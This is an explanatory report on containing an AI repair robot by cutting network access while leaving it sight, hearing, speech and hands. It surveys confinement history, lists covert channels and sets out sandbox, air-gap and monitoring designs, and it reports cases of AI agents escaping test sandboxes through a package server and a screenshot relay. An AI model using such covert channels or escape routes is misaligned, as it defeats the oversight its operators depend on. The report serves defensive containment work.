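# Containing an AI system by withholding network access and cyber tools while leaving it sight, hearing, speech and hands

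## What the practice is and where it comes from

Containment limits what an AI system can affect by limiting its connections to the world, whatever the system's aims. It complements alignment, which tries to train a system to have acceptable aims. One form gives a system sight, hearing, speech and hands, roughly the connections a person has at a workbench, but withholds a network connection and any software for attacking computers.

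One invented example is a bench robot that repairs household electronics. It has two arms, a camera, a microphone and a loudspeaker. A customer brings in a dead radio and describes the fault aloud. The robot opens the case, finds the burnt part, solders in a new one and explains what went wrong. It has no network link, so it cannot look up a circuit diagram online, order a part or send a message to its manufacturer.

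The main reason to build the robot this way is that nobody can yet inspect a model and certify its aims. If the model had a bad aim or made a bad mistake, the damage would start at the bench, with a ruined radio, a burn or a lie to a customer. These harms are real, but they happen in one room, in front of people. The same model with a network connection could do harm in many places before anyone noticed. A second reason is that repair takes eyes, hands and some conversation, but doesn't obviously require a network connection.

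### What a model can reach

"The AI" in the bench robot is several things, and containment depends on keeping them separate. One is the model, a large file of numbers produced by training. The file does nothing until a computer uses those numbers to calculate an output from an input, such as a sentence or a camera image. The output may be text or codes that stand for sounds or movements.

Other software, which engineers often call a harness, has to run the model. It loads the model file into memory, supplies the inputs and determines what happens to the outputs. Some outputs go to the loudspeaker as speech. Others are requests to use a tool, which is software the model can call in order to act, such as a web browser or a command line, which passes typed instructions to a computer's operating system.

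A tool call on the bench robot would begin with the harness giving the model a description of the available tools. The model then produces a short text, in an agreed format, that names one tool and fills in the details, such as an instruction to close the left gripper gently. The harness reads the text, confirms that the tool exists and passes the instruction to the gripper's motor controller. A sensor reading comes back as part of the model's next input. If the model produced a correctly formatted request to open a web page, the harness would find no such tool, and the only result would be an error message.

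A model affects the world only through channels that people connect. A channel is any path by which information or physical effect passes into or out of the system, intended or not. Most of the difficulty comes from unintended channels. For example, a cheap camera may contain a Wi-Fi chip that the builder didn't mean to include. The harness is also software, and a bug in it may let through a request that should fail.

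Sandboxes and air gaps are standard tools for restricting a system's channels. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits a program's access to the machine and network around it. *Sandbox*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a program that has only essential permissions and usually cannot reach the file system or the network. An air gap is stricter, because the system has no network link, wired or wireless, to other computers. People can still carry data across by hand on a USB drive or something similar, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. The bench robot has an air gap around the whole machine, and it might also have a sandbox inside so that the model cannot rewrite the software that limits the force of its arms.

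It should also hold no credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system. Credentials need separate attention because they can be only a few characters long, and anyone who gets those characters out of the room can use them to access a system on another continent.

### From confined programs to boxed AI

The problem of confining an untrusted program is much older than any AI system that would need containing. In the early 1970s, many users shared each large computer and often ran programs that other people had written. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to such a program. The program might do its job properly and still pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would generally see no sign of it. Lampson wanted a way to confine any program so that it could not leak the data, whatever it attempted.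 People who contain an AI system want the same kind of guarantee when they choose not to rely on the system's aims.

Lampson lists several ways a program could leak data. It can write the data to a file that its owner reads later. It can encode a few bits in the amount on the bill for the service, because the owner must receive a copy. It can open and close a file that another program is also trying to open, and each attempt gives the second program one bit. It can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, while a cooperating program on the same machine reads the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson pointed out that with a suitable code, the message gets through reliably however faint the effect is, provided it is not zero, though this may take a very long time.

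He called this last sort of path a covert channel. This report uses the term for any path that carries information although nobody built it to. NIST's *covert channel* entry adds the condition that two cooperating parties must be involved, so a flickering status lamp on the bench robot leaks nothing unless something in the room is reading the flicker. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI system that controls its processor's cooling fan and could use it to send Morse code.

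Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program. He judged it "quite impractical", since even innocent requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer should determine everything the program puts into its channels, and that the operating system should enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating false disk activity. He accepted that enforcement might be burdensome, and suggested as a less demanding alternative that the customer accept some leakage and cap its rate. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Steven Lipner came to a similar view in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he found that designers could close the file and billing paths with little burden, but that closing covert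 channels seemed to slow the machine unreasonably.

The principle that does most to justify the bench robot also dates from 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight rules for designing secure systems. One of them, least privilege, is that each part of a system gets only the access its job needs. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. Under a companion rule, fail-safe defaults, designers start from no access and add permissions one at a time. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, something stops working and a user complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition breaks nothing and may leave a security hole open for years.

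Under these rules, anyone who wants to add a connection to the bench robot must justify it. The robot gets a camera because repair requires sight. A network cable would also have to be needed for the work, and the chance that it might be useful later is not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer who breaks one should look harder at that part of the design.

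About four decades after Lampson's note, people worried about very capable AI took up the problem, often under the name "AI boxing". Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol that might delay harm from a superintelligent system while people still benefited from it. Lampson's program leaks because its owner wrote it to leak, but a boxed AI might look for leaks that nobody had thought of, and might also talk to its keepers.

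James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy did the most practical work. Their paper *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) applied the principle of least privilege to AI and named internet access as the most obvious channel to block. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) sorted the available measures by how much they burden the people using them. Light containment covers firewalls, software sandboxes and other convenient measures that a research team will readily accept. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as specialised hardware or live outside supervision. Heavy containment is for a system that might find any existing flaw, and it can mean reducing the output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order.

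They did not think an air gap was enough, because disconnecting a machine from the internet does not stop the system inside from tampering with its tests, its monitors or its own hardware. Software barriers were also weak, since every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They proposed stacking several dissimilar barriers and adding alarms, so that one bug would not open the whole container. Turchin (2021) similarly borrowed the layered defences of nuclear power plants and treated confinement as one additional measure among others.

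Babcock and colleagues had a laboratory in mind, though, and the bench robot works in a repair shop. They regarded containment as a tool for testing a system until its developers could give it better safety properties, and they agreed with sceptics such as the writer Vernor Vinge that it was no long-term solution. They were also somewhat reassured that few people would ever deal with the contained system, since a laboratory can screen and train them. The bench robot's restrictions would have to hold for years, among customers the shop can't screen and who have never heard of a covert channel.

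### Between the oracle and the software agent

The best-known boxed design is the oracle, an AI system that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Armstrong developed the idea in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), where the oracle is confined, has no physical manipulators and can be reached only through text messages. Ideally, he would have given it no real control over moving parts, for fear that it might build itself the means to manufacture things.

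By that standard the bench robot's setup looks reckless. The robot has two arms, a soldering iron and electronic components, and some of the broken devices on its bench are phones and routers with radios. It can also converse with people, the channel that worried Armstrong most. He thought persuasion would be a boxed system's fastest route to power, and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-playing experiments, in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and talked three of five gatekeepers into releasing him.

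Some of Armstrong's case for oracles still applies. He argued that people with radically different politics could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, but would never agree on the values to build into a free-roaming AI. Repair has some of this advantage, since nearly everyone agrees on what a working radio is, and the robot, unlike an oracle, can fix one.

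By contrast, the ordinary software agent of 2026 has no body but usually has a network connection and a command line, and often credentials for its user's accounts. It may work for hours unsupervised. It may well run in a sandbox, but the sandbox has openings because most of the agent's work involves other machines. Its failures can therefore affect remote systems, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

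The bench robot can thus do more inside its room than an oracle can, but far less outside it than a software agent can. The rationale is that human-like channels are slow, local and easy to watch. An arm moves one object at a time, in view of anyone standing there, and a voice carries a few metres. Over a network, a program can contact thousands of remote machines in a minute through encrypted connections that a bystander cannot read, and it can send copies of itself. Armstrong counted copying among the great advantages of a mind in software, because developers can train it once in a skill and then duplicate it as often as they like. An air gap is meant to stop the system from making such copies itself. The idea is plausible, and later sections test it against what happened when people built and attacked restrictions of this kind.

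Speech is so slow that it creates a real barrier to a model escaping by copying itself. Suppose the model's file takes up 100 gigabytes, or 800 billion bits. A network link that carries a billion bits a second could copy it out in a little over 13 minutes. Reading it aloud would take about 500 years, even at a generous 50 bits a second. This barrier doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions, but it doesn't stop short messages. At the same rate, the system could speak a random twelve-character password, which contains only about 79 bits, in under two seconds, and it could ask a customer to plug in a network cable in not much longer.

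## Listing the channels and deciding which to grant

Even speech, slow as it is, can carry a password, so a builder can't tell whether a channel is safe from its type alone. The danger depends on what could travel along the channel, how fast, and who or what is at the other end. The builder should first write down the task, since only the task can justify a channel, and then record these details for each channel.

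The description of the task should be narrow enough to rule out some channels. "Find and repair faults in household devices that customers bring to the bench, and explain the repair aloud" justifies a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker and arms, and leaves ordering parts and taking payment to the shop's staff, who already have a computer for that. A broader description, such as "Help customers with their electronics", would also justify a phone line, a web browser and a payment terminal.

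The builder also needs a list of outcomes to prevent. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes this an early step in building a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm if deployed in a particular setting. "The system won't cause a catastrophe" is too abstract to check, so the paper recommends that developers replace it with concrete statements, such as that the model's weights (the numbers in the model file) won't leave the server.

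The method was meant for catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, but it also works for a repair shop. The bench robot's list might have four entries: the model file leaves the shop, the robot acts on a computer somewhere else, a customer's photos or passwords reach another person, or the robot seriously injures someone. A ruined radio isn't on the list because the shop can pay for it.

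### The two claims behind an isolation argument

The builder then has to show that the restrictions prevent those outcomes. Clymer and colleagues divide an argument from isolation into two claims:

1. The system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels.
2. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome by acting through those channels.

An air gap and inspection both support the claim that there are no other channels. Someone can open the robot's case, check each part for a radio and try to make a connection from inside. Neither measure shows whether the intended channels are safe. To judge that, the builder has to find out what the model could do with a loudspeaker and two arms if it tried to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues recommend assuming that the system will use the best strategy available to it. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker,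 looks for such strategies and tests whether the system could carry them out. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a red team is unlikely to think of everything.

Approving a channel makes it easier to defend the claim that the list of channels is correct, but harder to defend the claim that a model with those channels can't do serious harm. If the robot's camera contains a Wi-Fi chip that nobody noticed, the list is wrong and the argument fails. If the builder knows about the chip and approves it, the list is correct, but the builder must now show that a model with a wireless connection can't do serious harm, which is much harder than showing that there is no chip.

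When the shop installs a more capable model, the robot's wiring stays the same, so most of the inspection still counts. But the red team has to repeat the tests of what the model can do with its voice and arms.

Clymer and colleagues rated isolation as strong on practicality and on the confidence it could give, but much less promising for very powerful systems because it would limit their usefulness. They thought isolated systems could not automate even half of cognitive tasks, since most require interaction with the world. The bench robot's camera, voice and arms recover some of that usefulness, but they also add intended channels to defend.

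### Making the list

People who connect factory machinery and power stations to networks have a similar problem. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with seven partner agencies, covers computers that control physical equipment. It warns that an unsecured radio link may be part of the network's edge even if it is missing from the network diagram. Suppliers may also include undocumented components. For the bench robot, then, a complete parts list is a better starting point than the wiring diagram. The builder should then list every file that the robot's software reads or writes, and follow each path until it ends at a person or another machine.

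The builder records several properties of each channel, including its direction, data rate and reach. Direction comes first because an input-only channel can't leak information, though it can still bring in harmful instructions, such as a note that someone holds up to the camera. The data rate determines how much information can pass in an hour or a year. Reach is how far an effect can spread, including through whatever the receiver is connected to. If a phone is listening, the robot's words may travel far beyond the room.

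Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the effect. For example, the bench robot can redo a bad solder joint but can't take back a password it has spoken aloud. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an incident that the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, publicised in August 2026. An AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

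The last entry is who or what is at the other end. The NCSC recommends separating links between people and machines from links between machines, because they need different protections. A program may immediately carry out a strange request that a person might find suspicious.

Some channels, such as the update port, are easy to forget because they have nothing to do with repairing radios. Every robot needs software fixes, and whoever supplies them can change almost anything else about the machine. If the technician plugs a USB drive into the robot and then into an office computer, the drive can also carry data out.

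Logs can give the robot's model an indirect route to the network, even if they only record what the robot did. Suppose the shop has another AI system that summarises the logs each evening and emails the owner. The bench robot's model now supplies text to a system with an email account, and that system might treat a line in the log as an instruction. A shared disk creates the same problem if the robot saves files where the billing program reads them.

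A large model may also need more computing power than fits inside the robot, so a builder might run it in a rented data centre. The robot would then send out camera images all day and receive movement commands in return, so there would be no air gap. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) includes this link in its general plan of a software agent, where the model may run locally or on a remote service. The plan also includes the agent's saved memory, which can preserve malicious text and influence later behaviour. In the repair shop, one customer could use that memory to affect how the robot treats the next.

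Other AI systems within earshot also belong on the list, such as a voice assistant with internet access on a customer's phone or a second robot at the next bench.

The table gives plausible entries for the bench robot. The robot is invented, so the rates are rough figures for ordinary parts.

| Channel | Direction | Bits per second | Reach | Can the shop undo the effect? | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
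| Camera | In | Millions | The bench and anything people hold up | Mostly, by clearing the robot's memory | People, labels, screens |
| Microphone | In | About 39 from a person, possibly far more from a machine | A few metres | Mostly, by clearing the robot's memory | People, phones, radios |
| Loudspeaker | Out | About 39 to a person, possibly far more to a machine | Earshot | No | Customers, staff, any device with a microphone |
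| Arms | Out, with touch readings coming in | About 40 as gestures | The bench and any device with buttons | A solder joint, yes; a burn, no | People, devices under repair |
| Repaired devices | Both | Up to billions through a data cable | Anywhere the customer goes | Not after collection | Customers, and any network the device joins |
| Update port | Both, unless the builder makes it one-way | Hundreds of millions | The whole robot, and the next computer the drive enters | Usually, from a saved earlier version | Technician, manufacturer |
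| Logs | Out | Thousands | Every program that reads them | Not once a program has acted on them | Staff, monitoring software |
| Shared storage | Both | Hundreds of millions | Every program with access | Partly, from backups | Other programs |
| Saved memory | Both | Hundreds of millions | Later customers | Yes, if someone notices | The same robot, later |
| Other AI systems within earshot | Both | As for the loudspeaker and microphone | Whatever those systems can reach | No | Voice assistants, other robots |
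| Link to the model's computer | Both | Millions to billions | The shop if local, the internet if remote | Not if remote | That computer and whoever runs it |
| Fan noise, lamps, power use | Out | Usually low | The room or the building's wiring | No | Only a device that is monitoring them |

The builder also has to look at combinations of rows. The camera could read the Wi-Fi password printed on a router on the bench, and the arms could type it into a phone that is waiting for a new battery. The robot would then have a network connection that the table doesn't list. Clymer and colleagues likewise say that developers of large deployments should assess each part alone and then how the parts could interact.

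The table goes out of date when someone replaces the camera or puts a smart speaker on the counter. Industrial-systems guidance hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recommends a "definitive record" that staff update with every change to the system. A shop could do this by printing the table and requiring everyone to amend it before plugging anything in.

### What the data rates rule out

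The figure for speech comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading versions of the same 15 texts. They estimated the average information per syllable in each language, in bits (one bit is a choice between two equally likely options), and multiplied it by the number of syllables per second. Vietnamese syllables carry about 8 bits and Basque syllables about 4.8, but people tend to speak faster in languages with less informative syllables. The mean rate was 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10. The researchers left out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, so real conversation conveys fewer bits per second.

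If the AI uses its arms only to gesture, they convey information no faster than speech. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on the memory people use to produce speech, reports that sign languages seem to convey information about as fast as spoken ones.

The size of the model file is less certain. *text compression can help secure model weights*, an online post about preventing theft, puts a leading model at roughly one terabyte, and a commenter on the post suggests one to ten terabytes. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so reading it aloud at 39 bits per second would take about 6,500 years. A network link of one gigabit per second would transfer it in about 2.2 hours.

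Even if someone compressed the file a hundredfold, to 10 gigabytes, the robot would still need 65 years to speak it, compared with 80 seconds to send it over the network.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the computers that hold its models' weights, so that any theft would be slow enough for staff to detect and stop. To set the limits, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which produced something like a channel list.

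A company with millions of users can't set the limit very low, because it has to send them answers. The post on text compression estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, so a cap at that level would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by only about a day. The bench robot speaks to one customer at a time, and would produce about 0.4 megabytes if it talked for 24 hours without a pause.

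A slow channel prevents bulk copying, but it doesn't stop a short secret or a persuasive sentence. A 256-bit key, long enough to protect a bank's most sensitive data, takes under seven seconds to convey at the average information rate of speech. Even reading it out as 64 separate characters would take only about half a minute at two characters per second. The only way to prevent the robot from revealing secrets is to keep them away from it, so the shop has to consider secrets on sticky notes and router labels in view of the camera as well as those in the robot's memory.

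A few bits can also be more useful to a receiver that already knows a lot. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt a problem and then write ten yes-or-no questions for a larger model. The larger model could work out the questions itself, so it only had to send its ten answers, at one bit each. Of the problems that the small model had failed and a stronger model had solved, the small model then solved 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

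Much of that improvement came from the extra thinking, though. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on several tests. On geometry problems it recovered 28% alone and 37% with the larger model's answers, but on competition mathematics problems it did slightly better alone. Rinberg and colleagues give a builder some reason to worry about brief exchanges between AI systems, but they don't show that ten bits can usually transfer a strong model's abilities.

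### When a machine is listening

The limit of 39 bits per second applies to people. Coupé and colleagues attribute it to the effort of producing dense, rapid speech and the difficulty of understanding it, neither of which limits data sent from a loudspeaker to a microphone.

A standard formula from information theory gives the most that a noisy channel can carry:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

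Suppose the robot's loudspeaker and a nearby phone share 10,000 hertz of usable bandwidth, and the signal is 100 times as powerful as the noise. The capacity is 10,000 × log₂(101), or about 67,000 bits per second, roughly 1,700 times the information rate of speech. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take just under four years, and a 10-gigabyte file about two weeks. This is a theoretical maximum. Echoes, cheap parts and people moving about would keep a real link well below it.

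The available measurement is far lower. *MOSQUITO* (2018), a paper on secret sound links between computers, cites a 2013 experiment in which laptops 19 metres apart communicated at 20 bits per second, about half the rate of speech. That link had to be inaudible and work over a long distance, so it is a poor guide to how fast two devices on the same bench could communicate. The builder should treat the high rate as possible in principle and not rely on the low one.

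For the bench robot, it matters more that people couldn't hear the link than how fast it was. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of attacks on air-gapped computers, notes that most covert sound channels use frequencies above the range of human hearing. Part of the case for giving a robot a voice is that people nearby can monitor what it communicates, but they can't monitor sounds they don't hear. Even at 20 bits per second, the link would deliver a 256-bit key in about 13 seconds.

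### A rule for granting a channel

The builder should start with no channels and ask, for each candidate, what the task would lose without it, what harm it would add and whether a narrower version would do. The answers should come from the task description, the list of unacceptable outcomes and the table, so that someone else can check them.

NCSC recommends a similar written case for any new industrial connection, covering its purpose, its benefits and the possible effects of a compromise. The case should also name a senior person responsible for the risk and explain what happens if the connection fails. A robot that can't work without a remote computer will stop mid-repair if the link fails, possibly while holding a hot soldering iron.

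Under this rule, the builder should refuse the robot an internet connection for looking up circuit diagrams and give it a library of manuals on a local disk instead. Without any diagrams, the robot would struggle with unfamiliar devices, but the library would meet most of that need. An open connection would also give the robot a path to machines all over the world.

The robot can have a loudspeaker because explaining the repair is part of the task. It is still worth adding a filter to the circuit to remove frequencies that people can't hear, which would have little effect on the speech. The filter wouldn't stop the robot from hiding a signal in audible sound, so staff should still keep other voice-controlled devices away from the bench.

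Updates and logs are necessary, but neither needs a permanent two-way connection. NCSC recommends enabling links only when needed. For the robot, that could mean putting a locked cover over the update port and giving a technician the key. Logs could go out through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A diode doesn't make the data safe to read, as NCSC points out, so a log that feeds another AI system remains a risk even if nothing can come back.

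The hardest case is a data cable for diagnosing faulty laptops. The cable lets the robot read the laptop's own error reports, which it can't get by measuring voltages, but it may also let the model write to a machine that will leave the shop and join a network. A cable that physically allows only reading would be a good compromise where the laptop supports one. Where it doesn't, and the possible harm is on the list of unacceptable outcomes, the builder should leave that kind of repair to a human technician.

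## Cutting off the network

At least three useful arrangements lie between an air gap and live internet access. Each step towards live access makes more work possible but also makes containment depend on more software and more people.

### From an air gap to live access

With an air gap, everything the machine needs must already be on its disks or be brought in by hand. This suits a job with predictable needs, such as repairing common household devices. The air gap depends on someone having checked the machine's parts for radios, and on nobody plugging in a network cable to save time. It has a real advantage over a firewall, because a typing mistake in a settings file can't connect the machine to the network.

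A builder who can't fit the model inside the machine can limit the machine to one connection, to the computer that runs the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this the default for tests of a model's hacking ability, after incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during such tests. The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model's API, through which programs send input to the model and receive its output. Testers should verify this isolation before every evaluation.

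Anthropic's rule also keeps the API keys outside the sandbox. One way to do this is to run a small relay program on a separate machine. The sandbox sends the relay a request without a key, and the relay adds the key and forwards the request only to the model's address. Code in the sandbox can then use the model but can't read the key. However, some providers let a model search the web or run code on the provider's own servers, and if those features are on, the one approved connection still leads to the internet.

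Some jobs need outside material, such as a software library or a reference page. A separate machine can download selected web pages or software packages and store copies for the sandbox to read. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, before July 2026 the company's research sandboxes got their software packages from internal copies of public collections, and some also had a web cache.

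The safety of a stored copy depends heavily on what happens when the sandbox requests something that isn't there. If staff filled the store in advance, the request fails. If the store fetches missing items on demand, the request goes out to the internet, along with whatever text the program wrote in the address, which can include a message. OpenAI illustrates this with a made-up web address in which one agent gives its answer to a test question and asks other agents for another answer. Similarly, a request for a file named after a customer's password would give the password to whoever runs the outside server, even if no such file exists.

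With an allow-list, the firewall permits live connections to named destinations and blocks all others. The bench robot could use one to download circuit diagrams from a manufacturer or order a capacitor from one supplier. An allow-list depends on every destination behaving as the builder expects, which is hard to guarantee for a site that accepts uploads or fetches pages for its users. Traffic to such a site is usually encrypted, so a simple firewall can identify a connection's destination but can't distinguish a download from an upload. OpenAI's agents used a public screenshot service as a relay. The service opened a page they had written, ran its code and returned the results as a picture.

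The loosest arrangement is monitored live internet access. It permits almost any online task but depends on the monitor detecting harmful actions in time. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect ones, to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For outside testers who need the internet, Anthropic plans to assess case by case whether it can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its assigned scope.

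A monitor that only raises an alarm gives much weaker protection. OpenAI aims for its monitors of model reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. In that time, a one-gigabit-per-second link can carry 225 gigabytes, which is more than the size of many model files. OpenAI therefore also looks for unusual volumes of data on its approved connections.

### Where the model runs

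Many of the most capable models are available only as online services. The builder can keep the air gap by putting a smaller model on board, or accept a boundary with the tools on one side and the model on the other.

In the cyber tests, the model runs in a data centre and produces commands as text. The commands run in a sandbox that can reach nothing except the model. This boundary works well when the tools are the dangerous part. It also keeps the model file out of the test environment, where code that escaped the sandbox could reach it.

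The same boundary would have drawbacks for the bench robot. The camera images sent to the data centre would show customers' belongings, and sometimes their screens. Anyone who took over the remote service would also control the robot's two arms and soldering iron. The model would run on a machine that nobody in the shop can inspect, in a data centre with many other connections.

Delay alone is probably not enough to rule out a remote model. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a robot arm had to put a toy bear into a box. The large part of the model ran on one computer, and a smaller part, which produced the movements, ran on another along with the control loop. With one second of delay added to each exchange between them, the arm succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when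 nothing moved and in 7 of 10 when the researchers shifted the target as the arm reached for it. A competing method failed all 20 attempts. Ten attempts per condition is very few, so the result is only suggestive. The stronger objections to a remote model are that it needs an open network link and that it loses control of the robot when the link fails.

Putting the model on board removes the network link but brings the model file into the shop. A thief could steal the disk, which an air gap doesn't prevent. If the manufacturer wants to keep the model secret, it has to encrypt the disk and make the case hard to open. If anyone can already download the model, a stolen copy would add little to those already outside the shop.

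A third possibility is to run the model on a larger computer in the shop's back room, connected to the robot by a cable and to nothing else. The model can then be much bigger than one that fits in the robot's body, and the air gap surrounds two machines instead of one. The shop has to buy the computer and inspect it as carefully as the robot.

### What on-board models can do

The models that move robot arms already run without a network. Engineers call them vision-language-action models because they turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes one that takes text, images and the robot's joint positions, and produces only numbers that drive the motors.

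*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind tested it on two robots introduced only in the last stage of training. With more training time per task, its success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. The new model still failed about one time in four on the better of the two robots, and Google DeepMind lists unfamiliar tasks, which a repair shop gets every day, as a known weakness. So far, the company has released the model only to trusted testers.

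This model outputs only movements, so it can't hold a conversation. In Google's design, a separate reasoning model handles conversation, plans the steps and tracks progress, and Google DeepMind (2026) supplies it through an API. A robot built this way could therefore move its hands offline but would need a network connection to talk. For an air gap, the builder needs a second local model to listen, plan and explain.

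Some computers can run AI models on board a robot. NVIDIA, which sells computers for robots, says that its entire GR00T N1.6 movement model runs on its Jetson Thor computer. It also says that two versions of Cosmos, a model that reasons about camera input, run on its Jetson line. In September 2026, NVIDIA published instructions for running models that can reason in multiple steps on Jetson computers, and noted that such models had until recently been too large.

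Much cheaper boards can handle the movement part. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs eleven movement models on ordinary processors and graphics chips. Memory was the main obstacle. The researchers tried seven models on a small robot computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and five fitted. One of the five, BitVLA, restricts its main weights to three possible values, which let them shrink its file from 5.6 gigabytes to 1.34. On that computer, it completed all 200 attempts at a set of simulated pick-and-place tasks.

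In simulated tasks with longer sequences of steps, success fell to 83.5% for BitVLA and 89% for a larger model, GR00T N1.7. This is partly because the chance of a failure grows with each added step. If a repair has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole repair succeeds only about 82% of the time, unless the robot can notice a failed step and redo it. Nguyen and colleagues also ran their software on real robot arms, but neither they nor Google DeepMind tested anything as delicate as soldering inside a radio. An offline robot may not yet be able to do the bench robot's whole job.

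Losing the network probably harms planning and conversation less. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The lag is shorter for a shop with room for bigger hardware. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January. A model some months out of date should be good enough to explain a blown fuse.

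### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

Any network rules need equipment to enforce them, and the model's code must not be able to change that equipment. How strongly the two are separated depends on how much they share.

A container shares the most with the rest of the machine, including the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and network connections. The program inside has its own files and its own list of running programs. A container starts quickly and uses almost no extra computing power, but its security depends on the kernel handling hundreds of kinds of request without a mistake. One serious kernel bug can give the program control of the whole machine.

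A virtual machine has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor presents it with what looks like a complete computer and passes its requests to the real hardware. A program that takes over the kernel inside controls only the virtual machine, and it needs another bug, in the hypervisor, to get out. The hypervisor can also accept far fewer kinds of request than a full kernel does. A micro virtual machine reduces them further by leaving out most of the simulated devices, such as graphics and USB, because the code for each one could contain a bug.

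If the robot's model and its motor controller run on separate computers, they share no processor or memory, so the model can affect the controller only by sending messages along the wire between them. The controller's program for reading those messages can be a few hundred lines long, short enough for one person to check. A cautious builder still has to ask who can update the controller and whether the two computers share a power supply or a disk.

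Sharing hardware also leaks information even when the software has no bugs. Two programs on one processor usually share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When one program loads new data, it pushes out some of the other's, and the other program can measure the slight delay when it next reads that data. Many such delays together can reveal what the first program has been doing. Lampson's programs signalled through a shared disk in much the same way.

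### Why two barriers are better than one

Anthropic admits that before its July incidents it relied largely on a single layer of defence for these tests, the configuration of the test environment. When an outside company left internet access open by mistake, nothing else was in place to stop the connection.

As a made-up example, suppose two firewalls each have a faulty rule on 1% of days. If their faults are unrelated, both will fail on about one day in 10,000. But if a fifth of the faults have a shared cause, such as a technician copying the same bad rule to both, both will fail on about one day in 500, roughly 20 times as often. This is why the independence of the barriers matters more than their number. Two firewalls of the same make, with the same password and settings file, give little more protection than one.

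The arithmetic also covers only accidental failures. A capable model may look for a day when both barriers are open, or for a way to open them. This is why OpenAI argues that each security goal needs several overlapping controls and that no one should assume any single control is fully robust.

In July 2026, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls were separate from that machine, so they still worked and blocked the connection. The agent later got out by exploiting a flaw in the server that supplied software packages, which the controls allowed it to reach.

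As a first response, OpenAI required every job in that research environment to run in a micro virtual machine, initially denied all outbound access, and removed the package server. The permanent design, which the company was still putting in place when it published the report, assumes that any job, service or computer may already be under hostile control.

High-risk code has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and the other in the infrastructure of the whole cluster, a large group of linked computers. Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce the rules. Further controls are meant to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network restrictions or opening a new way out.

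OpenAI bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. These jobs may use only a cached web service, and only when a specific task needs it. Other research jobs may also use that service, and may have it fetch live pages with OpenAI's case-by-case approval. All other permitted traffic goes to a short list of approved destinations.

Anthropic's broader changes are similar. It has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, and moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. Neither company has air-gapped its research. Their researchers need software packages, large shared clusters and sometimes web pages, while a repair shop needs much less. The bench robot can therefore use a stricter design than either company while giving up far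 less.

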